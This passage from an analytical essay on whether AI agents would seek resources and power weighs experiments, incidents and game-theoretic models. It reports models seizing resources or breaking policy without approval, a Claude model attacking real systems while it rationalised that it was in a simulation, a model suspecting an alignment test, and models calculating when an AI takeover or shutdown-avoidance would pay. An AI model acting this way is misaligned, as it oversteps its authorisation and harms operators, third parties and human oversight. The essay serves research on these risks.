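Gemini 3 Flash also complied 100% of the time when the instructions mentioned no penalty, so adding a small fine made it much less likely to obey. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. They argue that standard deterrence theory can't explain the result, but it may be able to if the model expected something worse than a small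 fine when no penalty was mentioned. In a related test, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the instructions included news that another company had been fined. That looks like a change in what the model expected to happen, although it might also have taken the news as a sign of what companies ought to do.

In this experiment, a company would get the savings and pay the fines, and the purchase was a toner cartridge. The results show that the expected penalty can change what some models recommend to an employer. They don't show whether a model would weigh a risk to itself the same way, or try to get resources nobody had asked it to get.

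Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) study something closer to resource acquisition in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the model had to stop a cloud service from running out of credits, and it could take credits from another team without the required approval. The models took a shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs.

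The biggest change came when the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that the honest alternative was to leave the task unfinished. Shortcuts rose from 4 out of 210 runs to 37 out of 210. In the credits task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from the other team, while GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and stopped. In Carlsmith's terms, blocking the official procedure lowers *S* and therefore the break-even probability. In a version where the shortcut was allowed, making it useless for the task cut its use by 7.6 percentage points, as expected if some models chose it because it was useful.

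Telling the models that success was critical made no difference to how often they took the shortcut. The formula predicts this, so the result doesn't count against the idea that models weigh costs and benefits. If finishing the task becomes ten times as important, finishing it honestly also becomes ten times as valuable, and multiplying every value in the formula by ten doesn't change the break-even probability. When the official procedure was open, the models completed the task about 99% of the time, so higher stakes gave them hardly any extra reason to cheat.

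A much larger study gives less support to the idea that models calculate whether misbehaving is worth the risk. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and collected more than 600,000 responses. It independently varied twelve features of the situation, including whether the text implied that a human would review the model's actions and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The effects of these two features were mostly small and often went in the unexpected direction, although both should matter a great deal to an agent that maximises expected utility. Giving the model a goal, or a conflict between its goal and what people wanted, had much more consistent effects.

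Whether misbehaviour would work had only a weak effect on the models' behaviour, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive misbehaviour. They add that some models may have missed the hints about whether it would work, because these were subtle while the goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs. Okamoto and colleagues stated the fine in dollars, which may be why they found a stronger response. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) also reports that opportunities and ready-made excuses affected rule-breaking more consistently than pressure did.

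A penalty deters an agent only if the agent minds it. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), most of the AI agents that received a sanction committed another crime, typically within an hour of game time. The paper suggests that deterrence may depend more on the goals in an agent's instructions than on what happens to the agent. Becker's *f* is the cost of the punishment to the offender, and for these agents it may have been close to zero, however severe the sanction looked to the people who designed it.

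The experiments suggest that today's models respond to costs, but inconsistently. When models misbehaved, they were nearly always pursuing a task that somebody had set. None of these studies measured how much risk a model would take to build up resources for its own later use, and a forecast of resource seeking would need that measurement.

### Believed costs and true costs

An agent can act only on the chances and penalties it believes in. Suppose the insurance agent thinks it has a 90% chance of getting the server, but the true chance is 30% and failure means shutdown. Since 90% is above the threshold of 62.5%, it will try, and on average it will check 480 cases instead of 1,000. Its decision is reasonable given its beliefs, and the only error in its net usefulness calculation is the chance of success.

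False beliefs can also make an agent too cautious. In one of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, a Gemini model refused to get around a restriction, reasoning that if it broke the policy, "I'd fail an alignment test". The researchers found clear signs of such suspicions in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. If it does, its good behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do when it thought nobody was checking.

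Agents can be wrong about the harm they cause as well as the risk they run. The agent that counted the harm to the clinic's patients as equal to 700 cases would not steal the clinic's server even if success was certain. But if it comes to think there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the clinic is imaginary, the theft becomes worthwhile, even though it cares about patients as much as before.

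Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises, so the models did have access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

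Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. A forecaster who knew the true situation and assumed the model did too would have expected much more restraint.

Anthropic's further tests make it doubtful that the false belief caused the attack. Researchers replayed parts of the incident with extra signs that the internet was real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route in every replay only when it received an explicit message that the target was on the public internet. An agent that minded the harm only slightly might behave like this, since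 it would stop only when the harm was practically certain.

The model's stated belief may also have resulted partly from its decision to continue. When researchers paused the replay soon after the model had chosen its plan and asked about the effects, it usually answered that it might be affecting real systems. It gave this answer much less often as the attack went on. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% and continued.

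An agent that adjusts its estimates to suit a plan it has already begun is harder to forecast than one that makes honest mistakes. Random errors would make it sometimes too bold and sometimes too timid, but these errors are mostly in one direction, and raising the true penalty may do little to prevent them.

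## Conflict and competition over resources

Other agents can respond to an attempt to acquire a resource, whereas a fine or an audit usually stays the same whatever the agent does to avoid it. A competitor can spend more to get the resource, and its current holder can defend it. The chance of success and the cost of trying therefore depend on what others decide, and a resource that others hold or want usually costs more than an equally useful one that nobody has claimed.

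### Several agents after one prize

The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of such contests. Suppose *n* agents want a prize worth *V* to each of them. Each chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of the total spending, as in a raffle. The losers get nothing back. If an agent spends *x* and its rivals spend *Y* between them, its expected net gain is

*V* × *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

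The agent should keep spending as long as one more unit adds more than one unit to its expected winnings. It stops when *V* × *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² equals 1. If everyone reasons this way and spends the same amount, then *Y* is (*n* − 1) × *x*, and solving for *x* gives

spending by each agent = (*n* − 1) × *V* / *n*²

Each agent wins with probability 1/*n*, so its expected net gain is *V*/*n* minus this spending, which comes to *V*/*n*².

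Suppose several agents compete for a second server that would let the winner check 1,000 more insurance cases. They spend time on applications, and we can measure that time by the number of cases they could have checked instead.

| Contenders | Each spends | Total spent | Expected net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

The server's gross usefulness is 1,000 cases in every row. Each contender nets a quarter of that when there are two contenders and a hundredth when there are ten. With ten, the contest uses up 90% of the server's value.

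Entering is still rational in every row, because a gain of 10 cases is better than nothing. But a little extra work can change that. If filling in the first form takes as long as checking 50 cases, entering is worthwhile with four contenders, who would each gain 62.5 cases before subtracting the time spent on the form, but not with five.

Agents that value the prize less gain much less from competing for it. Suppose the server is worth 1,000 cases to one contender and 500 to the other. The first spends about 222, wins two times out of three and nets about 444 on average. The second spends about 111 and nets only 56 on average.

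The results depend on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. If each agent's chance is proportional to the square of its spending, two equal rivals each spend half the value of the prize and, on average, gain nothing.

### A race for unowned stars

Competition can use up the value of a resource even before anyone owns it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson imagines many colonies spreading from star to star. Whoever reaches a star first gets it, and nobody can enforce a claim in advance. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", most of which don't survive the trip.

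Hanson's first result is that, once the pattern of expansion has settled, each colony at the leading edge produces on average only one seed that survives to found another colony. To see why, suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and two survive. It could instead launch 500 seeds earlier, before it had grown as much, and one would survive. Its descendants would stop growing in number but would get ahead of everyone else. Colonies that do this become the new leading edge, and the process continues until they can't gain any more speed by giving up growth in numbers.

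A new star can supply vastly more energy than it takes to reach it, which is why space probes looked like such a favourable case of self-financing acquisition. In Hanson's race, the colonies at the front use that surplus to stay there. Unlike Tullock's contenders, Hanson's colonists don't have to calculate how much to spend. Colonies that spend less on the race fall behind, so those at the front are the ones that spent heavily, whatever their reasons.

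Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry skip resources that take long to exploit. Competition can therefore make agents take *less* from each place than a single patient agent would, and leave them with little net benefit from what they do take.

The result depends on colonists competing for many generations without agreeing on who gets what. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations, whereas in a model of long-distance settlement it acts over only a few. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how our descendants treat their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate. They wouldn't have to race for the stars if they could divide them up beforehand.

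### Why a deal is usually better than a fight

The two agents competing for a server could also do better by coordinating. If they tossed a coin for it, each would expect to gain 500 cases instead of 250. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) applies the same reasoning to states. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so he asks what stops them from agreeing beforehand on a division that both would prefer to fighting.

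Suppose A and B both want a prize of size 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.7. Fighting costs A 0.1 and B 0.15, whoever wins. Then

value of fighting for A = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

value of fighting for B = 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15

A prefers any share above 0.6 to fighting. B prefers any share above 0.15 to fighting, which leaves A up to 0.85. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.85. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width is the total cost of fighting.

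Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize. If both sides care little about winning, even a minor skirmish counts as a large cost. If A values the prize ten times as much and the damage stays the same, *c*<sub>A</sub> falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the range starts at 0.69. An agent with a very ambitious goal therefore has to get more before it prefers peace.

Fearon also assumes that neither side likes gambling with the prize, so each would accept half of it rather than an even chance of all or nothing. This seems reasonable for most governments, but some goals would violate it. Suppose A needs at least 90% of a computing centre to finish a calculation, and any smaller share is useless to it. Fighting is still worth 0.6 to A, but B would give up at most 85% of the centre, so they can't make a deal unless B can offer something else.

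### What strength is worth in peacetime

In the simplest version of Fearon's model, A takes as much as it likes of a resource worth 1, and B chooses between accepting this and fighting. Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of winning a war and knows that fighting would cost B 0.15. A then takes 0.85, and B accepts. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, it can take 0.95. Becoming stronger is therefore worth 0.1 to A, even though nobody fights. If the weapons cost 0.04, their net usefulness is 0.06.

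An agent that would never gain by fighting may still gain by being able to fight. Evidence that war is a bad investment therefore doesn't show that acquiring weapons, or the money and energy to make them, is a bad investment.

B has the same incentive to arm. Suppose each side's chance of winning a war is its share of total spending on weapons, and the two always divide the prize peacefully in proportion to those chances. Each side then spends a quarter of the prize on weapons, as in Tullock's contest, even though it never uses them. The agreement saves them the cost of war, but together they still spend half the prize on arming.

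### Why bargains fail

Rational agents can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both because each knows things about itself that the other doesn't. Suppose A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 60%. Given their costs of fighting, A won't accept less than 0.8, and B won't give up more than 0.75. No deal is acceptable to both whenever A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than the total cost of fighting, which is 0.25 here.

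Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan had better information but couldn't use it to negotiate a settlement. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their army, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

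Agents can also agree about who would win and still fight. Suppose A knows that its chance of winning is 0.7 but doesn't know whether fighting would cost B 0.05 or 0.25, which are equally likely. If A takes 0.75, B will accept either way. If A takes 0.95, B will accept only if its costs are high, so A has an even chance of getting 0.95 or a war worth 0.6 to it. That averages 0.775, which is more than 0.75, so A should take the risk. B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say so even if they were high.

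Bargaining can also fail because one side can't credibly promise to keep a deal. Suppose A and B divide a prize of size 1 this year and another next year. A's chance of winning a war is 20% this year but will be 80% next year, and a war this year would settle who gets both prizes. With the same costs as before, fighting now is worth 1.45 to B and 0.3 to A. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 1.5 over the two years and A 0.5. But B can get at most 1 this year, so A would have to leave it half of next year's prize. B knows that A will be strong enough by then to take 0.95, so it attacks now.

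Fearon observes that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not necessarily an attack. The rising state may even gain by limiting its own growth. If A could keep its chance of winning next year down to 40% and let B have all of this year's prize, B would be no worse off than if it fought, and A would get 0.55 next year, more than the 0.3 it can expect from a war this year. Here the resources that would have made A stronger have negative net usefulness, even if they cost nothing to acquire.

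The same problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. Resources are especially likely to cause this kind of dispute because something useful for many purposes is usually also useful in the next conflict. Fearon adds that the sides can avoid the problem if they can transfer the resource in instalments small enough that none sharply changes either side's chances of winning.

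An advantage from striking first also makes peace harder to keep. If A would win 80% of the time by attacking first and 60% of the time if B did, the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war shrinks to between 0.7 and 0.75. If the figures are 90% and 50%, at least one side would do better by attacking, whatever the division. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself, but a narrow range leaves less room for other mistakes.

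Finally, some things, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war but thinks it is rarely the real obstacle to a deal, since the sides can usually add money, take turns or draw lots. He mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that the bargaining range isn't empty even when the prize is indivisible. In the original example, both sides would prefer a lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability 0.7 to a war with the same odds. The difficulty would be getting the loser to accept the result.

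### Earning resources or seizing them

*Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (Barnett, 2024) makes a similar economic argument that AI systems could live peacefully with people whose values they don't share. A machine that only wanted paperclips could work for wages and spend them on paperclips. If AIs could own property and sell their labour, they could accumulate wealth lawfully. A takeover, by contrast, might fail, and its planners would risk exposure each time they recruited an ally. War is also usually less efficient than trade.

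The argument doesn't require AIs to be kind. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that simple economic models already assume people don't care about one another, yet don't generally predict war merely because two parties want different things. Barnett observes that a restaurant and its customers serve each other's interests without sharing values.

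Barnett expects a more skilled AI to earn higher wages, so greater skill would improve its lawful options as well as its ability to fight. Suppose the world's resources are worth 100 to an AI, and it could earn 60 of them lawfully. A takeover would destroy a quarter of them, leaving the AI with 75 if it won and nothing if it lost. The AI would need an 80% chance of winning to break even (60 divided by 75). If it became more skilled and could earn 70 lawfully, it would need a 93% chance.

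But a more skilled AI might also do less damage in taking over. If it would have 95 left after winning, the threshold falls to 74%. Barnett is right that being able to take over doesn't make a takeover worthwhile. Greater ability makes a takeover more attractive only if what the AI could expect to seize grows faster than its lawful income.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same test but expect the opposite result for a sufficiently powerful machine. Waser and Hall had argued that intelligent machines would behave ethically because of the benefits of trade and cooperation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent with no preferences about what happens to people will trade with them only while trade yields more than force. They think trade is reasonable to expect if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But they predict that the machine would rearrange the places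 where people live if it could gain far more by doing so and nobody could stop it.

Their model leaves out negotiation between powerful agents as well as retaliation. Fearon's model includes negotiation, and it shows that a guarantee of mutually beneficial bargains may be worth little to the weaker side. B can hope to keep at most 1 − *p* + *c*<sub>A</sub>, which is 0.4 in the original example. If A is certain to win and would lose only 0.01 by fighting, B can hope to keep at most 0.01.

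Suppose people need a tenth of the resources to live. Leaving them that much gives A at most 0.9, while fighting is worth 0.99. But if they also do work that A values at 0.12, leaving them alone is worth 1.02, and A should trade. The work has to be worth more than 0.09 to A, which is the 0.1 it gives up minus the 0.01 it would lose by fighting. The weaker side can survive by being useful to A or by increasing A's losses from an attack. If A is overwhelmingly strong and can do the work itself using fewer resources, it has no self-interested reason to leave people enough to live on.

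One reader raised this objection to Barnett, citing factory-farmed animals, which get little benefit from living among more powerful beings who trade with one another. Barnett replied that animals can't sign contracts or take part in a legal system, and that people don't regularly seize the wealth of pensioners or small nations, although both are vulnerable. The reply shows that weakness alone doesn't lead to expropriation. But pensioners also have votes, relatives and the police on their side, so anyone who robs them faces opposition from others too. Humans would have comparable protection only if enough powerful agents had reasons to defend human property.

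Another reader, Ryan Greenblatt, agreed that paying AIs could help, but thought it would work mainly in combination with safeguards. If people have a good chance of catching an AI that tries to cheat them, they have bargaining power.

### Whether an agreement would last

Barnett suggests that AIs would have their own reason to respect human property: each generation of AIs will eventually become obsolete, so it won't want a rule that lets the strong take from the old. A reader objected that a single AI's theft would hardly affect what later generations did, so it might as well steal. Barnett answered that laws would deal with individual thieves, and that the argument was meant to explain why AIs wouldn't expropriate humans *collectively*. The distinction is sensible, but AIs as a group could still adopt a rule that protected old AIs and not humans.

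In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein is more pessimistic about agreements. He applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He sets aside vastly stronger systems because the stronger side's losses from conflict approach zero as the gap in power widens.

Goldstein expects the two sides to have trouble agreeing on who would win. Scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory, and there are no past wars between humans and AIs to learn from. He recognises that both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. But they might analyse the evidence differently, and people who assume that machines will always be obedient might put their own chance of winning at 100%.

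He also expects AIs to become stronger over time, perhaps in sudden jumps, which would put humanity in the position of B in the two-year example. Some of the most likely subjects of negotiation would also change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to have an off-switch would be weaker in the next dispute, as would people who agreed to let an AI improve itself. Fearon's small instalments might help with an agreement on self-improvement, but only if the improvements didn't come in jumps.

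Even a war could remain limited if both sides respected some obvious boundary, such as a river or the line between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein worries that AIs may have no cities or civilians, and so would have nothing to protect by sparing ours. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So a side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

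These are reasons to expect bargaining to be difficult, but Goldstein doesn't estimate how likely war is. Several of them depend on policy, and he recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow and increasing trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs basic rights to make contracts and own property. They see the relationship between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has reason to attack although both would be better off at peace. Enforceable contracts would let the two sides trade, which would give each more to lose from fighting. They warn that such rights are not a complete solution, and an AI strong enough to ignore the courts would need some other reason to keep its contracts.

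Agreements among AIs might be easier to enforce. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. An AI that could bind its future self could solve A's problem in the two-year example by guaranteeing B half of next year's prize. But it could also bind itself to reject anything less than 80% of a disputed resource. If its rival had already done the same, they would fight over a prize that both would rather have shared, much as Schelling's buyer and seller can lose a sale because each has made a binding commitment.

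## Whether acquisition is worth it for most goals

The examples so far have mostly started from a known goal, such as checking insurance cases, but the weak thesis is about *most* goals. There are infinitely many possible goals, so we can't count how many favour acquiring a given resource. Philosophers instead imagine drawing a goal at random and work out how likely an agent with that goal would be to acquire the resource. The answer depends heavily on how they set up the draw.

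### Random desires

Gallow represents the desires of Sia, his superintelligent agent, by giving a number to every way the world could go, with higher numbers for worlds she wants more. We know nothing about her desires, so he treats the numbers as random, subject to three conditions. Every world's number has the same average. Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it. And knowing how much she wants one world doesn't help us predict how much she wants any other.

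He then specifies a decision and asks which act would have the highest expected utility for her. If she has *n* acts to choose from, he counts an act as convergent, in a very weak sense, when her chance of choosing it is greater than 1/*n*. He doesn't draw the decisions at random, because he knows of no natural way to do so.

Gallow's central result is that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer any act A to any act B as she is to prefer B to A. Any desires that favour A can be flipped, so that each world above the average is now equally far below it, and vice versa. The flipped desires favour B by the same margin, and his conditions make them just as likely as the originals. So a Sia with random desires is as likely to prefer spending 20 days applying for a second server as she is to prefer working on her insurance cases. This would still be true if the server were ten times as fast, or if the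 application took ten times as long.

The result therefore doesn't show that the costs of acquisition usually outweigh the benefits, because nothing is generally a cost or a benefit for agents like these. They are as likely to want fewer cases as more, and as likely to like the paperwork as to dislike it.

The equality between any two acts holds in both small-world and grand-world decisions, but we can conclude much less from it about acquisition in a small world, where different acts can lead to the same outcome. If Sia cares only about how many cases she checks, accepting a free server may help her and can't hurt, because she can leave it switched off. In a grand-world decision, she is as likely to dislike owning an unused server as to like it. How she spends her time is also part of the outcome, apart from its effect on the number of cases.

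The distinction also affects which acts she might choose when she has more options. Suppose Sia can bring about any world she likes for certain, or let a die decide. If she cares only about which world she gets, the die can never be better than all the certain acts. In a grand-world decision it can, because she might prefer not to know what is coming. Gallow proves that in such decisions a random Sia has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of choosing any given one of *n* acts. With ten acts that minimum is about 0.2%, but with three it is 25%, which is a concern if one of the three is to exterminate humanity.

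### Three tendencies, none of them towards resources

Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, but Gallow finds that when there are three or more, she tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act is sure to lead to a particular world, and two others could each lead to any of four equally likely worlds. If the values she assigns to the worlds are drawn at random from the same bell curve, she chooses the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. The value of an uncertain act is an average of several random numbers, so it tends to fall near the middle and is less often the best or worst.

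She also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she can choose between *a* and *b* with her present desires, or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires leaves two possible worlds open, and changing them leaves one. If she values all three independently and in the same way, her favourite is one of the first two with probability two thirds. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals.

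Sia tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers ten prizes, one each day, and ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize only if she prefers it to all nine others, so 90% of Sias with random preferences wait.

This last tendency, to allow more choices, looks the most like resource seeking, since money and energy open up choices. Gallow answers that it is not a tendency to make those choices secure. Suppose Sia can either stop and stay safe or play a round of Russian roulette, and she faces the same decision after each round she survives, up to ten rounds. She has eleven plans, and ten begin by playing. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she plays the first round about 91% of the time. A future without people might also give her fewer choices, because other agents keep presenting her with decisions.

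He doesn't think the other two tendencies favour acquiring resources either. The effects of new technology or greater intelligence are hard to predict, so pursuing them may leave more to chance. A plan to eliminate humanity would depend on how people responded, which is also hard to predict. People might threaten Sia's desires in some ways and help to satisfy them in others. And even if a tendency makes an act more likely than the alternatives, the act may still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

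Gallow is right that none of the three tendencies is a general tendency to acquire resources. But some resources do little except add choices, and the third tendency favours acquiring those when other things are equal. His verdict that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false" is also stronger than his evidence, which is that in *some* decisions a random agent is no more likely than not to pursue the items on Bostrom's list. Bostrom claimed only that they are useful in a wide range of situations, which allows for exceptions.

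### An act that resembles acquisition

A reader of Gallow's draft objected that none of his models includes an act that resembles acquiring resources or improving technology, and suggested a model that does. An agent has a million steps to change a long list of numbers that describe the world. At each step it can either change a number by 0.01 or improve its technology, after which it can change a number by 0.1 at each step. Gallow proved that any two complete sequences of steps are equally likely to be the better one. Yet nearly all the *best* sequences might begin by improving the technology.

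The reader is right about the logic. Any two tickets in a raffle are equally likely to win, but a person who holds 900 of the 1,000 tickets will probably win. Gallow replied that he had meant to prove things about every model, not about a particular one. He added that plans to gain power have the advantage of being more numerous and the disadvantage of being less predictable. He didn't know which would matter more in the reader's example.

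In a smaller example that we can work out, an agent starts at house 0 on a long road and has four days. Each day it can stay put or walk one house up or down the road. Or it can spend the first day fetching a bicycle, then on each later day stay put or ride exactly ten houses up or down. It has three options a day with or without the bicycle, and no outcome is random.

Suppose first that the agent cares about its exact route and values each route independently, as Gallow's conditions require. There are 81 routes on foot but only 27 by bicycle, because fetching the bicycle takes a day, so the agent's favourite route has only a one-in-four chance of involving the bicycle.

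Suppose the agent cares only about the house where it ends up. It can reach nine houses on foot and seven by bicycle, which makes fifteen in all because House 0 can be reached either way. If the agent tosses a coin when both ways are equally good, it fetches the bicycle about 43% of the time.

Finally, suppose the road is divided into ten-house districts. The agent starts in the middle of one and cares only about which district it ends up in. It can't leave its district on foot, but it can reach seven districts by bicycle. In this case, it fetches the bicycle about 93% of the time.

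| What the agent cares about | Fetches the bicycle if that takes one day | Fetches it if that takes three days |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact route | 25% | 4% |
| The house where it ends up | 43% | 23% |
| The district where it ends up | 93% | 83% |

A higher cost makes all three kinds of agent less likely to fetch the bicycle, but what they care about makes a bigger difference. When nearby outcomes have similar values, an agent has to go a long way to find something much better, so acquisition wins because bigger steps give the agent more control over the world. If each outcome's value is unrelated to the others, a distant house is no more promising than the one next door.

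Other readers criticised Gallow's independence condition for this reason, since we would expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. That expectation fits the goals people usually discuss. For example, a machine that wants paperclips would hardly care which of two routes it took to the wire factory. Gallow defended his conditions as the most natural way he could find to represent complete ignorance, and asked his critics to propose a better one. His request is fair, because the districts in the example are as much an assumption as the independent routes.

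Thorstad doubts that we should start from ignorance about which goals agents will have. Random goals represent what would happen if nobody used any judgement, but we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. If he is right, a percentage like those in the table is informative only to the extent that the random draw of goals resembles the way people produce real agents.

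### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for agents that move between states of their environment and receive a reward in each. It defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward that a perfect planner could collect from there, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state for ever can expect 1/2 per step, while one that can settle in the better of two can expect 2/3. Suppose the options that follow a first act include a copy of those that follow a second, with different states arranged in the same pattern. Under certain conditions, the first act is then optimal for "most" reward functions, meaning that if we swap the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the first act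 as favour the second. A model usually represents shutdown as a single state the agent can never leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it, at least for an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time.

Thorstad objects that this result is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to seek power by "accumulating resources to the detriment of any other agents", but don't prove it. An agent might keep its options open by looking after what it has. The bicycle example supports Thorstad, because acquiring a resource also keeps the agent from doing other things in the meantime. An average over unlimited time doesn't reflect this loss, since a delay of 20 days, or 20 years, doesn't change the average.

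Thorstad also questions the method of counting. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. It might count one sheep in one state and two in another. If Dreamland has ten states, the alternative has two, and the agent values all twelve independently, its favourite state is in Dreamland five times out of six. Most reward functions would then favour Dreamland. We could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument, which made shutdown look unattractive only because it was a single state.

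The dilemma is a good one, and it also applies to the bicycle, where the results depend on whether we count routes, houses or districts. It shows that we need to know which differences between outcomes matter to an agent before we can say how many options it has, though it doesn't show that agents would be content with shutdown.

Thorstad adds that swapping an agent's values around tells us little about the values it could easily have had. He gives the example that he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone can write down the reverse preferences, and many others that favour blackmail or murder, but that doesn't mean he lacks them by luck.

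### Power to avoid and power to achieve

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions than Gallow, since he doesn't require an agent to value different outcomes independently. His first two results show that agents with random goals tend to choose extra abilities when they don't have to give anything up. But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that in those cases no measure of power lets us predict, for every pair of positions, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

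Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Position A is better for avoiding a particular outcome, and position B is better for bringing one about.

| | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
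|---|---|---|
| Agent content with every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that wants only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent prefers A, because A lets it rule out the only outcome it minds. The second prefers B, because it needs a particular outcome and A can't raise the chance of that above a third. Nearly all randomly drawn agents will therefore choose A if nearly all are easy to please, like the first, or B if nearly all are hard to please, like the second. Both ways of drawing agents can satisfy Tarsney's conditions, since neither has to favour a particular outcome or rule out any other kind of goal completely. A ranking that put either option first would therefore fail for one of them.

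Calling the two positions equally powerful doesn't help, because equal power should mean that random agents are as likely to choose one as the other, and they aren't if most of them are easy to please. Tarsney considers a measure on which the positions are equally powerful, with both scoring about 0.65. For each set of outcomes, it finds the highest probability the agent could achieve of getting an outcome in that set, then averages over all the sets.

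Despite this result, we can predict the agent's choice without knowing which outcomes it likes, provided we know the general shape of its preferences. It prefers A when its two middle-ranked outcomes have a higher total utility than its best and worst combined. If its utilities for the four outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, it is equally likely to prefer A or B.

A household that cancels its fire insurance to invest in a business makes roughly this exchange, moving from A to B. It has acquired a resource, but whether it has gained power depends on whether it mainly wants to avoid ruin or become rich.

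### Near-absolute power

Goals matter much less if the agent can get nearly everything. With absolute power, the easy-to-please agent and the hard-to-please one would both have an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. Tarsney accepts that nobody is likely to have such power, but argues that something close to it would be almost as attractive. Suppose the agent could give any outcome a probability of 97%, leaving 1% for each of the others. The hard-to-please agent, which wants only one outcome, would expect 0.97, and the easy-to-please agent, which minds only one, would expect 0.99. The easy-to-please agent would still do slightly better in position A, where it could expect 1.

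As before, an agent with good prospects should risk less. If both agents are in position B and a failed attempt leads to an outcome worth nothing to them, the hard-to-please agent should accept up to about a 48% chance of failure, and the easy-to-please agent only about 16%. If the easy-to-please agent is in position A, it should accept no risk.

Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence will be more useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He contrasts this with a world of many powers, much like the present one, where even the strongest individuals can't hope for that much power. Seeking power there usually carries great risks and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. He writes that we may learn "relatively little" from the convergence results about what agents will do in such a world.

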